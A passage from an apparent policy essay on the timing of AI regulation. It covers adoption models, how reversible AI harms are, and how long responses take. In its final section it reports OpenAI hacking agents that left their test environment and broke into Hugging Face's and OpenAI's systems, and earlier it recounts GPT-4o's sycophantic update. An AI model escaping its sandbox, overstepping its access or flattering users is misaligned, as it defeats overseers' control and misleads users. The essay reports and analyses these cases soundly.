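If every sector could switch back, the optimal tax would fall to zero and early rules would be unnecessary. But this assumes that firms give up a harmful technology voluntarily. They do in the model because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would cost each firm at least as much as the new technology earns it. A platform that profits from disinformation would have no such reason to stop, so even a fully reversible technology may need a regulator with the power to make firms abandon it.

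### Learning by doing

Gans questions whether time alone brings evidence. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess unless AI is in real use. If people learn nothing about such harms during a pause, the pause only postpones the question.

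His own model has two periods. In each, a planner who acts for society chooses how widely to adopt AI, from not at all (0) to fully (1). Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner sees evidence of harm only if AI is used. If AI is harmful and she adopts it at level 0.4 in the first period, she has a 40% chance of finding out before the second.

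In an example with b = 1, d = 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, a gain in the second period is worth 90% of the same gain today. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below one third.

Suppose that she can learn by doing and can also scale AI back, and that the probability of harm is 45%. Full adoption in the first period has an expected loss of 0.35, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful, so she can stop if it is. The 55% chance that AI is harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period is worth 0.495 today. This exceeds the expected loss by 0.145, so full adoption is worthwhile for what she learns from it.

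If adoption is irreversible, full adoption still reveals the truth, but she can no longer do anything about it. Writing x for adoption in the first period and μ for the probability of harm, her expected payoff is

x(1 − 3μ) + 0.9 × [(1 − 3μ) + 2μx(1 − x)]

as long as she would go on to full adoption in the absence of bad news. The term x(1 − x) represents the value of learning. It is zero if she adopts nothing, because she learns nothing, and zero if she adopts everything, because she has no decision left to make. It is largest in the middle. Choosing x to maximise the payoff, and comparing the result with not adopting at all, gives these levels for the first period:

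| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 35% | 0 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 45% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 35%, the planner expects AI to do more harm than good and knows she can't withdraw it, but she should still adopt it about halfway. If no harm shows up, she can extend it to everyone else with more confidence. At 45%, the risk is too great unless she can reverse the adoption.

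Some of the thresholds in Gans's draft of January 2024 do not follow from his objective. The draft says full reversible adoption is best up to a probability of harm of (1 + v)b/(d − vb), where v is the discount factor. That would be about 90% in this example, but the minus sign should be a plus, which lowers the limit to about 49%. The draft's formula for irreversible adoption is also wrong, and would give 0.77 instead of 0.59 at a 30% probability of harm. These errors don't affect his general conclusions, but anyone using the formulas may want to check them against the version Gans published in Economic Policy in 2025.

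Gans summarizes those conclusions in a table, which shows how the chance to learn changes first-period adoption compared with a world where nobody can learn. An optimistic planner would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimistic planner would not.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

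Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about reversible adoption, though he presents his paper as a challenge to theirs. When people can easily scale AI back, the prospect of learning more about the harms gives them no reason to slow adoption, however they learn. The two papers disagree about irreversible adoption, where Gans's advice depends on how worried the planner is initially.

Both kinds of learning are plausible for some harms. Gans notes that testing before release works well for drugs, buildings and many physical products, where test results resemble what happens later. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For instance, a short classroom trial might show that chatbots make assessment harder and discourage students, but miss the new forms of personal tuition that develop over several years. A trial can also miss harms, for example if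 a social media algorithm changes behaviour only after it has spread. Gans leaves out one important worry, that AI will concentrate economic and political power, because he doubts that any amount of learning would settle what to do about it.

### How much use is enough?

In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to adoption, so only full adoption makes discovery certain. For many harms, this understates the chance that a small trial would reveal them. If a medical chatbot seriously misleads one user in a thousand, a trial with 3,000 users has a 95% chance of including at least one such case. Researchers would still need to notice the case and trace it to the chatbot, but they could do that without hundreds of millions of users.

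This makes a large difference to the example. Suppose adoption at a level of 0.1 would reveal whether AI is harmful as reliably as full adoption. With a 45% probability of harm, a trial followed by full adoption if AI proves harmless would be worth 0.46, compared with 0.145 for full adoption from the start. The trial would be worth about 0.38 even if the planner could never withdraw AI from the tenth who already used it. A small trial provides most of the benefit of learning by doing, and limits the harm if adoption proves irreversible.

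In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) similarly calls for more small-scale experiments with AI while it is still possible to limit the damage. He also wants governments to find ways to make adoption more reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption in a few sectors might teach society something, but leave the question to later research. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post on the first version of their paper, makes the same point in favour of speed, especially when adoption is selective.

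We can learn little from a trial in one town about what happens to wages when every employer uses AI, or to public debate when much of what people read is machine-made. Gans's argument is strongest for these harms because only wide use reveals them, but the Collingridge dilemma is also hardest to escape with them.

Someone also has to run the trials and report the results. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that an unregulated market is unlikely to deal with AI's risks in the way that is best for society. According to Gans, they find that developers generally have less to gain from learning about harms than society does. Each country can likewise learn from what happens elsewhere without taking the risk itself, so Gans expects too little learning overall.

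### An adaptive speed limit

Most evidence about AI will come partly from use and partly from the passage of time. A side effect might appear only after many people have used a system for several years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. In its model, an AI firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm is willing to take more risk than society would, because it escapes part of the harm or keeps an outsized share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator.

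They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given the evidence so far. Reassuring evidence lets the cap rise faster, and bad news can stop it from rising. Below the cap, the firm pays nothing and may scale as slowly as it likes.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit has the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how much risk it is willing to take, so she judges each policy by how badly it could turn out for society. No tax, fixed ceiling or more complicated scheme does better on that test.

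If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the best result she can get is the one she would get by running the technology herself, and the cap achieves it. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap, and society benefits when it does. Suppose that scaling up would bring society a gain of 1 or a loss of 3, but would bring the firm a gain of 1 or a loss of only 1. In a one-time decision, society would want to stop once the probability of harm passed 25%, while the firm would continue until it reached 50%. So a firm that stops voluntarily must have seen enough evidence of harm that society would already have wanted to stop.

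Their other theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A limit that looks sensible today may not later. The firm might speed up or hold back to influence the next rule, the regulator might learn something that makes the original plan pointless, or she might have less reason to enforce a limit once the technology has spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, then among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one she would never have reason to replace, so it works even if nobody believes her promises.

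The theorem assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society. It doesn't show that the policy would survive lobbying or a change of government. The policy with the best worst-case outcome may also do poorly in ordinary cases. A firm with good private evidence that its system is safe must still wait until the regulator sees her own evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the technology is irreversible, so they provide no independent evidence that AI is.

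A speed limit on AI development doesn't have to slow development now. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature. In their view, more powerful systems have not caused significant harm since then, and scaling has taught people a great deal. They may be right, but a good outcome does not show that the risk was worth taking, and harms that take years to appear would not yet be visible. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

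They also mention that going slowly gives people time to prepare by writing laws, doing safety research or developing vaccines. A delay can therefore be useful even if people learn nothing new about how dangerous AI is.

### The cost of delayed benefits

If AI would save lives, delaying it also means that more people die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a strong version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper about AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without a major medical advance. Considering only people who already exist, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop superintelligence quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully.

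A much simpler calculation than his shows that the argument depends on how much waiting reduces the risk. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise saves everyone who is alive when it arrives. Waiting a year is then worthwhile for people alive today only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A year of productive safety research might well do that, but a year in which nobody learns or prepares anything would not.

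The most important objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Bostrom himself made this point in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), arguing that if all potential future lives count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Whether to hurry therefore depends partly on a moral question that evidence about AI can't answer. The calculation also depends on the benefits being enormous, and delaying a slightly better office assistant by a year would do far less harm.

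International competition can also make delay more harmful. Marginal Revolution argues that the case for slowing down weakens if a rival nation has worse values. A country that slows down alone gives up some benefits and may not prevent the harm. But this concern applies much more to a pause in developing the most powerful systems than to rules on how domestic hospitals or banks may use them.

### From the pace of adoption to the timing of rules

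These models are about how quickly to use AI, not when to make rules for it. A government that defers rules lets firms set the pace, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms go too fast when they don't bear the full damage. Gans says he is concerned with the goal of adoption policy and doesn't examine whether governments need to intervene. His model can support fast adoption together with strict duties to report accidents and share data, since those duties would make the evidence more likely to reach someone who can use it. If a government put off those duties too, society might adopt AI quickly without learning about its harms.

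His planner also has powers that no real regulator has. When a sign of harm appears, she recognises it, and if adoption is reversible, she ends it before the next period begins. Suppose a regulator does both only some of the time, and AI otherwise stays in full use. In the example with a 45% probability of harm, full adoption is better than none only if the regulator succeeds at least 82% of the time. A regulator with a 41% chance of meeting all four conditions for reversing a harm would have half the required success rate.

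Gans also assumes that the damage ends when the use ends. Suppose instead that the planner can still withdraw AI after the first period, but any damage it has done continues through the second. With a 30% probability of harm, the value of full adoption then falls from 0.73 to −0.08, so she would do better not to adopt AI at all.

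## Which AI harms have been undone, and which have not?

AI harms vary widely in how long they last after people stop using the system. AI companies have corrected some faults within days, but in other cases the damage remained after they changed or withdrew the system.

### A faulty update, withdrawn in five days

The best example of a quick correction dates from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version showed sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also responded by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

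OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday its staff had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got it back first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

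The change to ChatGPT was easy to reverse. Users noticed it because it was sudden and affected everyone. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and had kept the old version, so it could switch back without needing anyone else's consent. The new version was only a few days old, so hardly anyone had come to depend on it.

OpenAI did less well before the release. It trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on a range of measures. For this update it added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main measure that had kept sycophancy in check. The model passed its automated tests. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Yet OpenAI's specification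 of how its models should behave has a section against it, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025).

A small trial can therefore miss a harm if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from this one because people enjoyed the flattery. If the model had become more flattering over a year instead of overnight, users might never have complained.

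OpenAI completely rolled back the update, telling users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that they were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". Most users had only received a few days of silly praise, which left nothing to repair. But the rollback didn't help anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement, say by quitting a job or cutting off a relative. OpenAI promised to improve how it tests and announces later updates, but not to find these people. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so if the update had led one in 100,000 of them to do something they couldn't take back, that would be 5,000 people.

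Restoring the old version also restored its faults. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that the company later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4o.

Other harms take longer to correct but are fully repaired. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking his flight. The airline refused to give him the discount. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal relied on the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, so Thierer's approach handles this kind of case well. Moffatt knew what he had lost, had a record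 of what the chatbot told him, and could claim against a company with money. Even so, he waited about 15 months for the ruling, and many people would not go to that trouble for C$812.

### Withdrawing a model that people rely on

OpenAI found it much harder to withdraw GPT-4o altogether. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed the older model for most users. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

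The company tried again the following year. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts that at about 100,000 people, which is probably too low because it assumes only 100 million daily users. This time OpenAI kept to its date, but it continued to offer the model through its API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end of that access.

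OpenAI took five days to reverse an update to GPT-4o and about six months to remove the model from its own app, and it will have taken about 17 months to withdraw it from the API. The main difference is how long people had used what OpenAI was removing. By August 2025, according to Wu, GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One user with a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write such posts for an audience, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general. Lai argues that the removal of choice helped turn private complaints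 into a collective protest, though Lai found only an association. If Lai is right, companies could make model withdrawals easier by giving more notice.

Users' attachment to an AI can also weaken the will to withdraw it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Unlike a regulator recalling a faulty car, one who wanted to remove an emotionally harmful chatbot might face opposition from the people she was trying to protect.

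But this case shouldn't count too heavily against reversibility. OpenAI was replacing an old product and did not present the withdrawal as an emergency. It would probably have stuck to the withdrawal in August if it had believed the model was putting many lives at risk. It also found a way to reduce the danger without removing the model. According to Wu, the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system might switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen.

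Withdrawing a model also does some harm. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve for GPT-4o much as they would for a friend. OpenAI quickly undid this harm for users who could pay by restoring access in August. It did not restore access in February, and some users tried to build their own versions through the API.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights (its trained parameters). OpenAI would then no longer have to run the model for anyone, but it could no longer withdraw it either.

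### Model weights

After the April rollback, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute noted that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model the same way. The developer of such a model can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone use it or delete the old one.

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the model had already spread too widely for Meta to regain control of it.

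A correction can come too late for AI models already in circulation, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose developers published its weights in 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the collection of image links used to train the model, included more than a thousand links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German organisation responsible for the collection, took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change the models people had already trained on the old one. At about the same time, the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the main hosting site, but other people's copies stayed online.

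Releasing weights is irreversible but not in itself harmful. Researchers and small companies use open models for work they could not otherwise afford, and most copies do no damage. Old weights also matter less as better models appear, and hosting sites can make dangerous models harder to find. These are good reasons not to restrict every release, but they are much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one determined user with a saved copy might be enough to cause the harm.

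If a government waits for evidence of serious misuse before regulating open models, it can still punish the people responsible and restrict later releases, but it cannot undo the release that caused the problem.

### Sexual deepfakes

Victims of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people, can often get a website to remove them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such content within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

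A 48-hour removal deadline is fast for a legal remedy, but an image can spread widely online before it passes. When fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024, one post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before the platform removed it. Most victims' images reach far fewer people, but those people may be classmates or colleagues, and for a schoolgirl a dozen viewers may be enough to cause most of the harm. A victim also has to learn that the image exists before she can ask anyone to remove it.

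Removing an image from a site stops further exposure there, but it doesn't delete copies on people's phones, make viewers forget what they saw, or return a victim to the school or job she left. She may win damages if she can identify whoever made the image, but often she can't.

Developers can do more by preventing harmful images from being made, at least when they run the image generator themselves. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, had it produce pictures of real women and some children in revealing clothes or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. X restricted the feature in stages and by mid-January had announced a block on editing images of real people in this way. The company could make such a change within days of deciding to, and could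 have made it before offering the feature. This remedy does not work for open image models, because anyone who runs a copy can remove the block.

Waiting to regulate does little to help victims of sexual deepfakes. Existing law may punish the person who made an image, and platforms can limit how far it spreads, but neither undoes the harm to the victim. People had been making sexual deepfakes since 2017, so the harm was predictable and regulators had little to learn by waiting.

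### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Several families have sued AI companies over deaths they blame on chatbots. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle her case and those of several other families. The settlements did not determine whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

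The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months. In a November court filing, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits over GPT-4o that month, four of them about suicides. Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so his parents' complaint is about the older model, the kind that the rollback restored for all users.

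No one knows how many deaths chatbots have caused. Suicide usually has several causes, and a transcript of what a chatbot wrote can't show whether the person would have died anyway. Chatbots may also have talked some people out of killing themselves, and those people don't appear in lawsuits.

The companies did change their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, 21 months after Setzer's death. Advocates of deferral can fairly point out that lawsuits under existing law contributed to the pressure for these changes. But the changes protect only later users, and any money a court awards a bereaved family does not undo the death.

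The possibility of fixing a harm later is therefore no argument for waiting when the harm may be fatal. Advocates of waiting would need a different argument, such as that a proposed rule would prevent few deaths or would cut people off from help.

### Doctors who work with AI

Loss of skill is harder to classify. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

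Before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the whole drop was real, about 39 patients had adenomas that the doctors would previously have found. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, also lower than before the system arrived, though that difference could be due to chance.

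The study has important weaknesses. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, which may partly reflect a return to normal after a few good months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

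*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and calls the result an early signal. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study cannot show whether their performance would have recovered if they had stopped using it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested this in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is easier to collect than the number of examinations that found an adenoma, but it is less well tested.

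| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the studies inconsistent, but both could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse without AI while they still use it on other days, and recover once they stop using it altogether. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI held steady.

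This is the most encouraging evidence for reversibility apart from the GPT-4o rollback, but it isn't conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a lasting drop from 28.3% to about 23%. Practice during the trial could also have hidden some loss of skill, especially among the less experienced. Every doctor had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Someone who learns with AI from the first day may have no earlier skill to recover, which would matter more if a whole profession trained that way.

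Even a temporary decline in doctors' skill can hurt patients. Doctors could re-examine patients whose adenomas they might have missed, but only if the hospital notices the decline and calls those patients back. A hospital can check for a decline cheaply by switching the AI off on some days and comparing results, as the Polish clinics did. If hospitals do this, it is reasonable to wait before making broader rules, because the comparison would reveal a problem while most doctors could still regain their skill.

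### How much of the argument survives

The table's final column is a rough judgement of how far the third premise of the argument for deferral, that people can correct harms later, holds for each type of harm. It does not determine whether any particular rule should be delayed, since waiting can be right even when some of the damage would be permanent.

The table probably makes AI harms look more reversible than they are, because it leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

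| Type of harm | Can people stop it? | Can they repair it? | How fast? | Who can act? | How much of the premise survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small financial loss from wrong information | Yes | Yes, with money | About 15 months for Moffatt | Companies, courts | Nearly all |
| Faulty update to a model on the developer's servers | Yes, by restoring the old version | The product, yes; what users did on its advice, often not | 5 days for GPT-4o | The developer | Most, where bad advice has minor consequences |
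| Loss of skill among trained doctors | Yes, through work without AI | Probably, though missed diagnoses may do lasting harm | Unclear; no significant loss after AI was removed in Norway | Hospitals | Most, if hospitals measure it |
| Emotional reliance on a model | Yes, but some users resist | Partly; withdrawal can itself cause grief | About 6 months to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The developer | About half |
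| Sexual deepfakes | Partly; private copies remain | No | 48 hours from a valid request under US law | Platforms, developers, courts | Little |
| Release of weights with dangerous capabilities | Not after people have copied them | No | Never | Only the developer, before release | None |
| Death | Only for later users | No | Product changes took 1 to 21 months after a lawsuit or death | Developers, courts | None |

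## How much can build up before a harm is seen and acted on?

OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update within five days because users complained immediately and the company controlled the product. Most remedies take longer, and the harm can keep growing in the meantime.

### From the first victim to a working remedy

A response to a harm has six stages:

1. Occurrence: the harm begins.
2. Detection: someone notices that something is wrong.
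3. Attribution: someone traces the harm to its cause.
4. Decision: someone with the power to act chooses a remedy.
5. Compliance: the people responsible carry it out.
6. Effect: the harm stops growing or begins to shrink.

Together these stages make up the response delay. In a hypothetical case, criminals start using cloned voices to impersonate people's relatives and ask for money. Banks notice the losses after eight months, and the police need another four to establish that the voices are fake. A regulator takes six months to order banks to hold suspicious transfers. The banks need four months to change their systems, and losses level off two months later. The delay totals 24 months, and the criminals have no reason to slow down before it ends.

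| Stage reached | Months since the start | Growth if scams double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 | 4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Attribution | 12 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Decision | 18 | 23-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Compliance | 22 | 45-fold | 8.8-fold |
| Effect | 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold |

With the faster growth, the problem becomes 16 times as large between when the banks first notice it and when the remedy works. Saving four months at any stage would halve the final number. Real scams could not double indefinitely, since criminals would run out of victims and people would become warier. A rise from 100 scams a month to 6,400 is easy to imagine, unlike one from 100,000 to 6.4 million.

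Waiting to regulate mainly lengthens the decision stage. A regulator that already has the necessary powers might act within weeks, but a government that has put off legislation must first draft and pass it. If it has also put off requiring accident reports, detection may take longer too. Existing law shortens the delay for some harms, such as fraud.

Attribution may be especially slow for AI. Paz argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) that many AI harms arise from the way models, companies and users affect one another, so investigators can't trace them to a single faulty part. He adds that companies adapt to rules, which can push a harm elsewhere even as compliance improves. His paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens, but his argument is a good reason to treat compliance with a rule and the rule's effect on harm as separate stages.

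### What is doubling?

The doubling times of four and seven months come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then uses those times to estimate the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. The paper found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

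METR's later *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used an expanded set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 even lower, at 89 days. At that pace, a 24-month delay would bring almost 300-fold growth instead of 64-fold. METR corrected a statistical mistake affecting its measurements in March, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but small differences in the doubling time greatly change the total growth over two years.

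METR gives several warnings about its current estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and agents do worse on messier work. The human times used to set the horizons also come from people new to the task, and someone who knew the project would often be quicker.

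METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ widely. When it added its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't have the staff to test every model. So even the people who track AI capabilities most closely learn about them with a delay, and their measure is now least reliable for the most capable systems.

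Longer time horizons don't necessarily mean greater harm. The harm that AI does depends on how many people use it, what they use it for and how well the safeguards work. A model that can complete longer programming tasks may do no more damage than the one before it, or even less if its developer has made it safer. No one has shown that AI harms as a whole double every four or seven months.

The trend is more useful for showing how quickly evidence goes out of date. If horizons double every four months and a rule takes 24 months, regulators who studied systems capable of one-hour tasks would end up regulating systems capable of 64-hour tasks. Assumptions about cyber risk can also become outdated in months rather than years, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software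 flaw and its use by attackers.

### When some of the harm goes away

Many harms don't grow exponentially, and some diminish without any new rule. Suppose that 100 units of harm arrive each month and 5% of the existing stock leaves. The units might be security flaws that attackers know about, with users fixing 5% of them each month. If the stock starts at zero, then after t months it is:

stock = 2,000 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ)

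The stock stops growing at 2,000, the monthly inflow divided by the removal rate. At that level, the 5% that leaves each month equals the 100 that arrives. After 12 months, the stock is about 919. The table compares the following year with and without removal.

| Action after 12 months | Stock after 24 months, with 5% removal | Stock after 24 months, with no removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 2,400 |
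| Halve the inflow | 956 | 1,800 |
| End the inflow | 497 | 1,200 |

If the government halves the inflow at month 12, the stock keeps rising slowly towards 1,000, because 50 units still arrive each month and only about 46 leave. People often misjudge such systems because they expect the stock to fall when the inflow does. The stock would fall only if the government cut the inflow by more than 54%. Even if the inflow ended altogether, the stock would take about 13.5 months to halve.

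The example also offers some support for waiting. If the government halves the inflow, the stock ends up near 1,000 whether it acts after six months or after three years, though the larger stock may hurt more people in the meantime. Without removal, every month of delay permanently adds another 100 units. A government therefore needs to know what removes the harm, and how fast, before deciding how long to wait.

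AI can change both flows. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes an Australian government warning of a "vulnerability storm", in which people find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) cites Mozilla's report that Claude Mythos identified 271 flaws fixed in a single Firefox release. If AI doubled both the inflow and the removal rate, the long-run stock would still be 2,000. The balance will probably differ between systems. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but an old government server may go unrepaired for months.

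### Two intrusions in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents have dates precise enough to measure the stages. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

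According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate and begin stopping the tests. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, it connected the intrusion to its agents. It told the public the next day.

In that time, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords or similar credentials and downloaded four private collections of code, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. That intrusion culminated on 19 July, six days after the one at Hugging Face ended, so an earlier response might have prevented it. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

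Nine days is a short delay, but that count leaves out the earlier signs. Staff noticed the problem long before anyone with the authority to stop it knew how serious it was. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to suspicious activity, but they let the test continue. When the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders who handled it didn't realise the significance of what the other team had seen. Counting from 26 May, the date OpenAI's timeline gives for the unauthorised internet access, the company took 55 days to understand what its agents were doing.

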